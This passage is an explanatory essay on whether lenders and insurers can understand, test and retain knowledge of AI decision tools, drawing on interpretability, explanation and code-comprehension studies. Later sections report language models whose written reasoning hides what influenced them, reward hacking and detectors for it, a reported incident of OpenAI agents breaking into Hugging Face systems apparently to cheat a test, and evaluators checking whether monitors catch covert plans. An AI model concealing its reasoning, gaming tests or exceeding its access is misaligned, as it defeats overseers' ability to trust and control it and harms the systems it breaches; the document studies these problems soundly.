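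A fair comparison would use planted faults. The organisers could build a set of credit models and give most of them one fault each, such as reading blanks as zeros, predicting the wrong outcome, using information that arrives only after the decision, or leaving the self-employed out of the training data. Some models should have no planted fault, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to every model would appear to catch every fault, despite being no use to a lender.

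The organisers would then randomly assign reviewers to three groups and give them all the same number of hours. One group would receive a year of monitoring reports, another the code and documentation, and the third both. The organisers would count the faults each group found, its false alarms, and the applicants the lender would have wrongly refused before the group found each fault. If reviewers would catch half the faults with monitoring alone and 70% with access to the logic, the experiment would need roughly 90 independent reviews of faulty models in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

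The organisers would have to decide whether the monitoring group may ask for new measurements. Forbidding this would be unfair to supporters of testing, who can point out that Badgeley and colleagues succeeded by designing a new test. But if the group may ask for new measurements, its members will do better the more they know about where faults tend to occur, which is partly knowledge of the logic. The organisers could run the experiment both ways and report both results.

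They should also give some reviewers in each group an hour with a person who knows how the records came about. A nurse could have supplied the decisive fact in the pneumonia case, which was that asthma patients went to intensive care. If that hour helped as much as access to the code, a lender could improve its reviews cheaply by inviting the clerk who handles application forms.

None of the researchers who studied pneumonia, fractures or sepsis made this comparison, but the silent trial in Boston shows how a lender could run part of it safely. The lender could score real applications with the faulty models in the background while its staff kept using the usual model to make decisions.

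To learn anything about cases like Robodebt, the organisers would need a second stage in which each reviewer reports a fault to a manager under pressure to launch the model on time. They would then count how many of the faulty models the managers withdrew.

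## Whether people can learn how complex models work

Making someone responsible for understanding a model is pointless if nobody can learn how it works. A clerk can learn a ten-line scorecard in an afternoon. A model that combines hundreds of decision trees is much harder to follow, although it usually uses a few dozen inputs that a person can name. A large language model, which processes and generates text, may contain hundreds of billions of weights, and even its developers say they don't understand it.

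People can easily overestimate what they understand, so a lender shouldn't just ask the model owner whether she understands the model. A better test is forward simulation, in which the tester shows her a new application and asks her to predict the model's output. If she can do this reliably, she has learned something about how the model behaves.

Someone can still score highly without fully understanding the model. The invented lender had 10,000 applicants and wrongly refused 300 over a blank income field. Someone who didn't know how the software treats blanks could have predicted the other 9,700 results correctly and scored 97%. Since the lender approved 60% of applicants, someone who knew nothing about the model could have scored 60% by predicting approval every time. A useful test therefore includes plenty of unusual applications and compares the owner's score with that of a colleague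 who has seen only the model's past outputs.

### Readable models and unusual cases

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used forward simulation on people with no special training. In their first experiment, 1,250 Americans estimated the prices of New York flats, most of them with a model's help. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its formula, which added up an amount for each input, or only its predictions. The researchers chose flats for which the two models gave the same rounded price, with one exception, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

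Participants who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, and those who saw the eight-input formula were worst, behind people who saw no formula. The researchers hadn't planned to compare the last two groups, but the result appeared again when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices. A sum of eight terms is very simple by machine-learning standards, yet people couldn't use it comfortably in a short session.

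Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom. The researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the models added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, far more than they were likely to be worth. Participants who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who couldn't.

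This probably happened because the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants read a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, and the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

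A lender could copy both remedies cheaply. Loan officers could record their own view of an application before seeing the score, and the software could flag unusual applications, such as those with no income entered. But whoever decides what counts as unusual will do it better if they know how the model treats each field.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that an organisation can protect its customers by showing everyone the formula. They also give some support to relying on tested performance, because participants pricing ordinary flats would have done better, on average, if they had accepted the model's figure instead of adjusting it. The results don't show that a validator would do badly, because the participants were members of the public paid a few dollars for a short online task, whereas a validator knows the business and may have weeks.

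### Shapley values

Nobody can read a model made of hundreds of decision trees the way they read a scorecard. Analysts usually rely on software that estimates how much each input contributed to a score. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and assigns each input the average change it makes to the score.

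Suppose a credit model considers only whether an applicant has a steady job (A) and whether she has borrowed before (B). The model gives a score of 10 to someone with neither, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both. This applicant has both.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B first, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
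| Average | 30 | 20 |

The credits add up to 50, the difference between her score of 60 and the starting score of 10. The lender can truthfully say that, under this way of sharing the credit, her job contributed more than her borrowing history. It can also average such credits over thousands of applicants to see which inputs matter most to the model overall. An input that the model ignores gets no credit, so the method can help an analyst spot an input that the model uses but shouldn't.

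Models with different rules can give the same two credits. Another model might score 10 with neither fact, 40 with A alone, 30 with B alone and 60 with both. A always adds 30 points in this model and B always adds 20, so their Shapley values are 30 and 20, as in the first model. But someone with a steady job and no borrowing history would score 30 in the first model and 40 in the second. If the cut-off were 35, the first would refuse her and the second would accept her. A clerk who knew only the Shapley values couldn't predict whether she would be accepted.

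In the first model, the two facts add 20 points more together than separately, which the averages don't show. Analysts have to calculate interactions like this as an extra step.

With real data, somebody also has to decide what it means for an input to be missing. Everyone has some income, even if it is zero, so software can't simply remove it. Instead, the software may substitute the average income or the incomes of other applicants. As with the reasons on the scorecard, the result depends on the comparison. An applicant who earns £30,000 may lose points for income when compared with people who earn £35,000, but gain points when compared with people who earn £20,000.

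Two inputs can be put in only two orders, but ten can be put in 3,628,800, so software needs shortcuts. Even an exact calculation can't show that the target was badly chosen or that the software read a blank field as zero.

### What data scientists make of the charts

Professional data scientists often misread the tools meant to explain models. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five of them used SHAP, a popular program for calculating Shapley values, to explain a model built from decision trees. The other six had a readable additive model with a chart for each input.

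The researchers prepared six common problems for them to notice. One closely resembled the blank income field. For 10% of the high earners, the researchers replaced the person's age with 38, the average in the data, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The charts therefore showed a sudden jump in predicted income at exactly 38. Only four of the 11 were suspicious. One of the others wrote of not being sure why age 38 had such a strong effect, but said that the explanation clearly showed it and it made sense.

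On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four of the problems were faults in the data itself. The group had 44 chances to notice one of these faults and did so 11 times. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because they were public and widely used.

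In a follow-up survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning, Kaur and colleagues rearranged the labels for about half of the participants, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, which is reassuring, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and just as willing to put the model into use. Participants who had the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who had SHAP, and found the work less demanding. One of the researchers, Caruana, had used additive models of this kind on the pneumonia records and may have favoured them, but the result is what one would expect.

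The most experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model with nonsensical explanations. This suggests people can learn to use these tools properly, though a standard tutorial wasn't enough. When choosing a validator, a lender should probably care more about whether she notices a jump at age 38 and asks what caused it than whether she has completed a course on SHAP.

Even a careful analyst may find that two methods of explaining a model give conflicting answers. Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that 84% had met this problem in their daily work. Both methods may describe the model correctly, as the two ways of ranking the reasons for a refusal did. An analyst who knows what each method measures can often explain the conflict, but one who doesn't may pick the explanation she prefers.

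People can learn a good deal about a complex model of tabular data, though seldom the full rule it uses to turn inputs into outputs. They can learn what each input means, what the model was trained to predict, how the software handles missing values and which inputs usually matter. They can also change an input and see how the output changes. Much of this knowledge is about the data and the code around the model, which are no harder to understand when the model itself is opaque.

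### The reasons that language models give

A lender might also use a language model to read the letters, payslips and bank statements in an application and recommend a decision. Such a model has no short list of inputs to vary, because it responds to every word. Its developers train it on text instead of writing its rules, and they don't know most of the rules that emerge. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares this to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

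Language models can produce explanations of their answers in plain English, and many now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is itself text that the model generates, and nothing guarantees that it describes the calculation that produced the answer. For example, a model may recommend refusing an applicant because of a colleague's hostile note in the file, but write a sensible explanation about her debts instead.

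Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 language models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The model's developer and training method predicted this rate better than its size did, so a lender can't assume that a larger model will give more reliable reasons.

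The rates also depend on how the answers are marked. In earlier work, Young used three automatic methods to mark the same 10,276 cases, and their results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between models may therefore come from the marking method, but the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too wide for that.

Young also searched for keywords showing that a model had used the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. A simpler explanation may be that final answers are shorter and leave most things out. Either way, a loan officer whose supplier shows her only the final answer will usually not find out about the hint.

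Stated reasons can also be unreliable when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions that had opposite answers. In one example, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India was further south than a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, saying that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat was further south than the river, it again answered no, this time saying that such a comparison was not meaningful between continents. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts.

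Each argument looks plausible on its own, and only comparing the two shows that the model applied neither consistently. Arcuschin and colleagues found such systematic contradictions in 13% of 4,834 pairs for the worst model they tested, GPT-4o-mini, but in only two pairs, or 0.04%, for the best, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They acknowledge that the contradictions could also arise because rewording a question changes the facts that a model retrieves. However, they could partly detect the bias towards yes or no in the model's internal activity before any reasoning appeared, so at least some of the reasoning was probably a justification for an answer the model was already biased towards.

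The figure of 0.04% is encouraging, but the reasoning in the other 99.96% of pairs wasn't necessarily accurate, because a model might answer both questions correctly and still have reached its answers in a way that its text doesn't mention. A lender could run the same check on its own applications by asking whether applicant 1 is a greater risk than applicant 2, and then asking the reverse. Contradictory answers would be a reason to distrust the model, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for trusting it.

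A model's written reasoning is still worth reading. If it gives the applicant's monthly income as £2,500, a loan officer can compare that with the payslip, and she can also check whether the argument is a good one. But she can't assume that the model used that argument to reach its decision, and a lender legally required to give the factors actually scored can't simply copy them from the text.

### Tracing the calculation itself

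Another approach is to examine the model's calculation instead of what it writes. The main difficulty is that a single unit in the network usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so a researcher learns very little from knowing that it is active. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by building a substitute for part of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitute has 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

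The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The trace showed a shortcut consistent with a memorised association between Dallas and Austin. It also showed a two-step route, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. To check the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated the ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

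This is much stronger evidence than a written explanation, because the researchers predicted the effect of changing the calculation and then tested that prediction by changing it. The method also revealed things that the model's text didn't. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the rhyme "rabbit" were active before it began the second line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

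The method has severe limits, however. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed only a small part of what the model was doing. The substitute model doesn't match the original perfectly. A successful trace also explains only one answer to one prompt, which Creel calls run transparency, so tracing how the model gets from Dallas to Austin doesn't show how it will treat a letter from a self-employed roofer.

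By late 2026 some researchers had moved on to narrower questions that may be more useful in practice, such as whether a model is doing a particular bad thing. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for analysing the inside of models, studied reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing it as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and detectors that can recognise the signal while the model is running. Such a detector can alert an engineer to a problem without showing how it started, and it detects only the kind of problem it was designed for.

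Researchers can also try to find out where a model's unwanted behaviour came from. According to Ai2, an American research institute, Goodfire used Ai2's fully open models to trace such behaviour to individual training examples and to test targeted fixes. This would be very helpful to a lender that wanted to know why a model treated certain applicants harshly. But Goodfire could do it because Ai2 publishes its training data and methods, and a lender that rents a commercial model normally gets neither.

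### What the developers know

The supplier of a language model may not understand the difficult parts of how it works. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be concerned. This complicates the view that organisations should divide the knowledge, with a lender leaving the difficult parts to its supplier.

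Developers have since had practical reasons to worry about how well they understand their models. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to find out how to cheat on a test. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's staff scrambled over the summer to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, and that its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, the startup in the title.

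Anthropic has its own researchers study how its models work, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists 27 of them. OpenAI has brought in outsiders for some of this work. But employing people to investigate a model is different from making one of them responsible for explaining it before release. A research team can reasonably report after a year that it understood a quarter of what it tried to, but a model owner with a duty to understand would have to say what that means for the other three-quarters and whether the company should go ahead.

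On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would let four organisations work inside the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of their assignments from the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce describes its own assignment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
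|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | The inside of models, in order to monitor and debug their training | Its own tools for analysing a model's internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run by trial and reward, including failures that its tests may have missed | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records |
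| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests and transcripts |

Only Goodfire's assignment is mainly about how the models work internally. The other three will mostly study what the models do and whether OpenAI's checks would catch it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes the question of whether reasoning relevant to undermining OpenAI's controls would be detectable. The answer depends on how reliable the models' stated reasoning is, and it matters because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't catch a plan that never appears there.

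Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are primarily for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may still be valuable, and a company that wants to understand its models has good reason to hire specialists. But a bank that uses the models will benefit only if OpenAI or Goodfire passes the knowledge on.

Transluce's six weeks were due to start in early December, so its report can't appear before 2027. It is taking no payment from OpenAI. It can ask for more access and will publicly report any access OpenAI refuses. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models available only inside the company. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

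Transluce says this is not comparable to the "employee-level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators in September. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees, she said, "help you find your blind spots". The nurse who could have explained why asthma patients survived pneumonia is a good example of what she means. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

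### A test before assigning the duty

An organisation can test whether it is reasonable to expect someone to understand a particular model. Suppose the lender has a candidate study its credit model for a month, with access to the code, the data and the people who handle applications. It then asks her to predict the model's decisions on 100 unusual applications, with blank fields, very short credit histories or irregular incomes. For comparison, a colleague who has seen only past applications and their results does the same.

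If the colleague gets 60 right and she gets 75 or more, luck is unlikely to explain the difference, and she has probably learned something from the model's inner workings that he didn't learn from its outputs. She should also predict what will happen to the same applications after a specified change, such as treating blank incomes as unknown instead of zero. The lender should let her answer "I don't know". A validator who is right about 70 applications and says she is unsure about the other 30 is much more useful than one who is right about 75 and equally sure of all 100, because the lender can send those 30 to a person.

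If several suitably trained people can pass, the lender can fairly make one of them answerable for understanding the model. If nobody can, assigning that duty would only create someone to blame. The lender should then choose a simpler model, limit the decisions the opaque one is used for, or openly rely on testing.

A similar test would show whether people learn anything about a language model from its stated reasons. The lender could give one group of loan officers the model's recommendation on an application with its reasoning, and another group only the recommendation. Both groups would then predict what the model would recommend if the applicant's income rose by £5,000 or the hostile note were removed from the file. If the group that saw the reasoning predicts no better, the reasoning hasn't helped them understand the model.

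Tracing methods would have to pass a harder version of the test, in which researchers examine a model before release, predict which kinds of application it will get wrong, and are right about applications they hadn't seen. A developer that could do this regularly would have knowledge worth putting in a contract. Lindsey and colleagues could usefully trace a quarter of prompts, which is well short of that standard.

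In the meantime, the lender can use the language model for a job that doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works. The model could read each payslip and copy the monthly income into a form, and the lender could then use a scorecard to make the decision. A clerk can check the figure against the payslip, and the person answerable for the decision needs to understand only the scorecard.

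## Whether an organisation can keep the knowledge once it has it

A lender may find an engineer who passes every test of how its credit model works and then lose her to a competitor. Even if she stays, her knowledge goes out of date whenever somebody changes the model.

Surveys give a rough idea of how much firms think they know about their AI. The Bank of England and the FCA published their latest survey of AI in UK financial services on 26 October 2026. *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (DIGIT, 2026) reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full version. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77% of firms said they had deep knowledge of AI they developed internally, compared with 24% for third-party AI. More than half had difficulty applying model risk management to suppliers' models.

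In 2024 the regulators had asked a broader question, and about a third of firms claimed complete understanding. The 118 respondents included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks, according to the Bank of England. Each firm gave one answer for all its AI, whether built or bought, so a bank that fully understood its credit-scoring tool but knew nothing about its fraud detector would probably have answered "partial".

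Neither survey can show whether firms keep what they know. Firms were answering their own regulators, and nobody checked their answers. The 2026 survey was also voluntary (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), so firms that were proud of their controls may have been more willing to take part. The regulators warned that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons between years. The gap between 77% and 24% is more informative than either figure alone, because a firm that exaggerates its knowledge of one kind of system probably does the same for the other.

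### What builders know that documents leave out

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build as they work, which he called their theory of the program. Someone who has this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world outside, justify why that part is the way it is, and see how best to change it. Naur thought documents could never fully convey that theory.

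One of his cases was about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second team wanted to extend it, and its builders gave them full documentation and personal advice. Several times the second team proposed additions that ignored features the documentation discussed at length. The builders saw the mistake instantly and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the builders' help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but a jumble of additions had made it useless.

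His other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The manufacturer's fault-finders had worked on it for years and relied almost entirely on their own knowledge of it and the annotated code. Programmers at the sites that used the system had its documentation and full guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

The lender's blank income field could cause the same trouble. Suppose a new engineer reads in the records that the software treats a blank as zero. The records don't include his predecessor's reason for choosing zero, which she had no need to write down at the time. The old application form wouldn't submit without an income, so a blank could never occur and any value would do. Knowing this, she would have objected as soon as the lender proposed a form that allowed blanks.

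Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and people discover it is dead only when they need to change it. A lender's default figures could therefore look excellent for years after the last person who understood its model had left.

Naur also claimed that rebuilding a program's theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible", which seems too strong. The software researchers Barn and Clark reply that people must be able to state such theories independently of the program. A newcomer could also run a few test applications to see what the software does with a blank, though she is much less likely to discover why somebody chose that behaviour. Naur's cases support the more modest conclusion that good documents may not be enough, even for capable and motivated people. He had no comparison team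 with better documents or more time.

When the developer of a machine learning model leaves, she takes with her the reasons for choosing the target, for leaving certain records out of the training data, and for the way the surrounding code cleans each input. She has no such reasons for the model's individual weights, because nobody chose them. Serious faults often lie in the choices people did make, as the pneumonia and sepsis models showed.

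### Code that nobody on the team wrote

A team can now lack an understanding of its own program even if nobody has left. People who write code by hand, even messy code, build at least a partial mental model of it, according to *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), but they may not if they accept the same code from an AI. Researchers call this gap in understanding cognitive debt or comprehension debt.

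*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured the gap with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of code alone and another with a language model's help, and read the description of a third task without solving it. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them. They had not told participants about this test in advance.

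| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the language model | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own work, but for only 34% of those in the code written with AI. The loss was modest. Programming took about 25 minutes without AI and less than 15 with it, while searching the code written with AI for errors took only half a minute longer. But each task involved a single small function, and participants searched for errors in the same session. An engineer who returns to a claims system after a year will remember less of either kind of code, and the experiment can't show whether the gap would grow or shrink.

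Oertel and colleagues also give some reason to take self-reports seriously. Participants who rated their understanding one point higher on a five-point scale took about 20% less time per error. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings rated their understanding of both pieces of code the same, although the group did worse on the one written with AI. They were rating code they had finished minutes earlier. A manager who fills in a regulator's survey about dozens of systems, most of them other people's work, is probably a poorer judge.

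Other experiments that Oertel and colleagues review suggest that the loss depends on how people use AI. Shen and Tamkin found that developers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI help scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they let the AI write the code. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major overall difference in comprehension among 21 people, but those who let the AI direct the work struggled to apply what they had done to new tasks. One of Oertel's own participants described their approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

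Accounts from working teams are similar. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) is a review of 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources. In these sources, cognitive debt can build up unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests, and people then find the code harder to maintain and debug. The review can't show how common this is, because its search terms included "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", which favoured sources by people who already saw a problem. Tavantzis and colleagues also point out that one developer's ignorance does no harm if a teammate has the missing knowledge.

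Some teams decide not to fill the gap. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who knowingly accept code they can't explain and, when it fails, ask the AI to diagnose and repair it. They then rely on regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. These developers apply to programming the view that tested performance is enough. Regression tests would not help the 300 applicants with blank incomes unless someone had thought to test for blank incomes.

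### Tools that change, spread and multiply

Suppose an insurer buys a tool to triage home insurance claims. The tool reads 12,000 claims a year and sorts them into queues for quick payment, ordinary handling or investigation. About 600 a year go to investigation, and those customers wait weeks longer for their money.

From the start, the supplier may withhold facts the insurer needs. If it doesn't disclose what it trained the tool to predict, the insurer can't tell whether a high score means that similar past claims proved fraudulent or only that investigators chose to open a file on them. In the second case, the tool's scores reflect the investigators' habits, including any unfair ones. The 2011 American guidance already took account of suppliers that keep their code secret. In the 2026 survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI.

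A supplier can also change the tool without notice. If an update makes it treat claims without photographs as suspicious, the number of claims sent to investigation might rise from 50 to 60 a month. That number commonly varies by about seven by chance, so an analyst would have little reason to worry after one month. But ten more customers a month would wait for their money, perhaps because they are old and don't use a smartphone.

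Retraining can make an employee's knowledge of a tool out of date, even when the supplier announces the change. She may have learned from experience that the tool usually sends claims above £5,000 to investigation. Then the supplier retrains it on data from a year when a great storm led thousands of honest customers to make large claims, and her rule stops working. What she knows about the tool's target and the meaning of each field will probably still be correct, so it makes sense for her to learn those parts thoroughly and recheck the rest after each retraining.

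Documentation goes out of date gradually. An engineer changes how the software reads a postcode, means to update the notes and is called away to something urgent. After twenty such changes, the notes no longer match the tool, and they may do more harm than having none, because a new employee will trust them.

People can start using a tool for new purposes without any change to the software. For example, a manager at the insurer might notice that the investigation queue contains many expensive customers and start using it to decide whose policies not to renew. No supplier notice or software log would record this, so the people who understand the tool may hear of it only when a customer complains.

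Finally, reviewers may have too many tools to cover. If a full review takes three weeks and a reviewer works 45 weeks a year, she can complete 15 reviews a year. In 2024 the median firm in the survey had nine AI uses, which one reviewer could cover in a year, but firms expected the median to reach 21 within three years. She could then review each one only about every 17 months. Large international banks already had a median of 49 and would have needed more than three reviewers to cover them all in a year.

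Firms can reduce this work by concentrating on their most important tools. Wraight reports that firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly material in 2026, which would be three or four out of 49. That number is manageable, but firms do the rating themselves, and an insurer might rate the triage tool low because little of the insurer's own money is at stake. According to DIGIT, only about half of the firms that completed the full 2026 survey reported periodic reviews of their systems, although 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards.

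### Remedies and their costs

Very little direct evidence shows which remedies work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, says that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. The case for each remedy for bought decision tools also rests mostly on experience and reasoning.

The insurer should ask for design information before it signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. It needs to know what the tool predicts, which records the supplier trained it on, how it handles missing answers and what its known weaknesses are. Someone at the insurer then has to read what the supplier sends and test whether it is true, because a contract alone won't give anyone there this knowledge. Most firms in the 2026 survey relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, but few claimed deep knowledge of what they had bought.

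Negotiating such rights takes time and legal fees, and a supplier can ignore a small customer's demands. The Bank of England (2026) held roundtables at which firms complained that contract talks were slowed because some AI suppliers knew financial regulation better than others. Several participants suggested that the Bank bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for suppliers. Small firms would probably gain most from these standards, since they would get by default what a large bank can negotiate for itself.

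The contract should also require notice of changes, a plain description of each one, and time to test it. A supplier with hundreds of customers may refuse to delay an update for one of them. If the contract allows it, the insurer can partly protect itself by running the same old claims through the tool every Monday and looking for results that have changed. If an update moves 1% of claims to a different queue, a random set of 100 old claims has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a set of 300 has a 95% chance. Once set up, the check takes a clerk perhaps an hour a week. It shows that something changed but not why, and it works better if the set includes plenty of odd cases, such as claims without photographs.

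A change should trigger a review even if none is scheduled. Epic's second sepsis model used a different method from its first, so a hospital that had just reviewed version 1 would have needed to start again when it upgraded. The triggers should include new software, a new claim form, a new use and the departure of someone who knew the tool. If the tool changes weekly, a full review each time would be far too expensive. The insurer could run a short test after each change and keep the full review for changes that affect many claims or alter what the tool predicts.

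The insurer needs two people whose knowledge overlaps, so that it keeps the knowledge if one of them leaves. Naur thought a newcomer had to work closely with people who already held the theory, much as a student learns a musical instrument, and his compiler case is some evidence for this. If the second person earns £60,000 a year, three months of this costs £15,000 in salary, or £1.25 for each of the insurer's 12,000 claims. A firm with 1,200 claims would pay £12.50 per claim, which may be more than the tool saves.

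The insurer should test the handover before the first person leaves. The successor can do the same forward simulation as the lender, predicting what the tool will do with unusual claims, while the person who can explain her mistakes still works there. For code that the insurer owns, it could use Oertel's method and plant a few errors in a copy. That method can clearly detect a gap in understanding, but nobody has shown that using it at a handover closes the gap. The test might take two people two days. An employee who resigns may be gone within a month, so it is safer to run the test every year with a deputy.

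For code written by AI, the practitioners whom Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed propose keeping changes small enough for a person to review, recording why the team made each decision, and using "comprehension gates", which hold back a change until somebody understands it. Industry participants at the roundtables in *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) increasingly keep specifications, prompts and logs of what the AI did alongside the code. These records cost little to store and may preserve some reasons that would otherwise be lost. But gates use up some of the time that AI saved, and a team under pressure to deliver will be tempted to approve changes that nobody understands.

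An exit plan sets out what the insurer will do if it loses the knowledge or its supplier fails. The insurer should keep its own copies of the claims, the tool's results and the cases in which staff overruled it, and it should be able to sort claims by hand. Handling one day's claims each quarter without the tool would test the plan and keep the handlers in practice, though work would be slower that day. Some participants at the Bank's roundtables expected switching suppliers to become harder as firms build AI into their core processes, so a plan that works now may no longer work in a year.

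UK regulators have begun to oversee some technology suppliers directly. The Treasury has designated four cloud providers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as critical to the financial system. But Wraight notes that firms remain responsible for their own supplier checks and contingency plans, so the insurer still needs both.

### Who must know what about the claims-triage tool

The insurer could divide the knowledge as follows. Each person has to demonstrate it when she takes the job and again after certain events.

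| Person | What she must know | How she shows it | What requires her to show it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | What each queue means, what the tool ignores and how to move a claim | Sorts ten past claims, including three that the tool got wrong, and explains when she would overrule it | A new form, a new queue or a new kind of claim |
| Performance analyst | What each figure counts and leaves out, and how much it varies by chance | Finds a fault that a colleague has planted in a copy of the monthly data | A new measure, a new version or an unexplained shift |
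| Logic owner | What the tool predicts, which records it learned from, how it treats missing answers and where it is unreliable | Predicts the queue for unusual claims, and the effect of changing one answer, and says where she is unsure | An update, a retraining or a new use |
| Deputy logic owner | Enough of the same to take over | Takes the same test separately | The same events, and notice that the logic owner is leaving |
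| Claims director | What the tool is for, what nobody at the insurer knows about it and how to stop it | Gets a customer's question answered within a day, and runs a day without the tool | A new logic owner, a new use or a contract renewal |
| Supplier's contact | What changed in each version and why | Gives written answers that match the insurer's own tests | Every release |

The logic owner, who is responsible for the insurer's understanding of the tool, and the performance analyst, who watches its results, may each catch problems the other misses. When the supplier changes how the tool treats missing photographs, the logic owner should get a notice. She then submits five test claims both with and without photographs, and finds the problem that afternoon. If the supplier sends no notice, she may suspect nothing, but the analyst might discover the problem by counting how many claims without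 photographs go to investigation.

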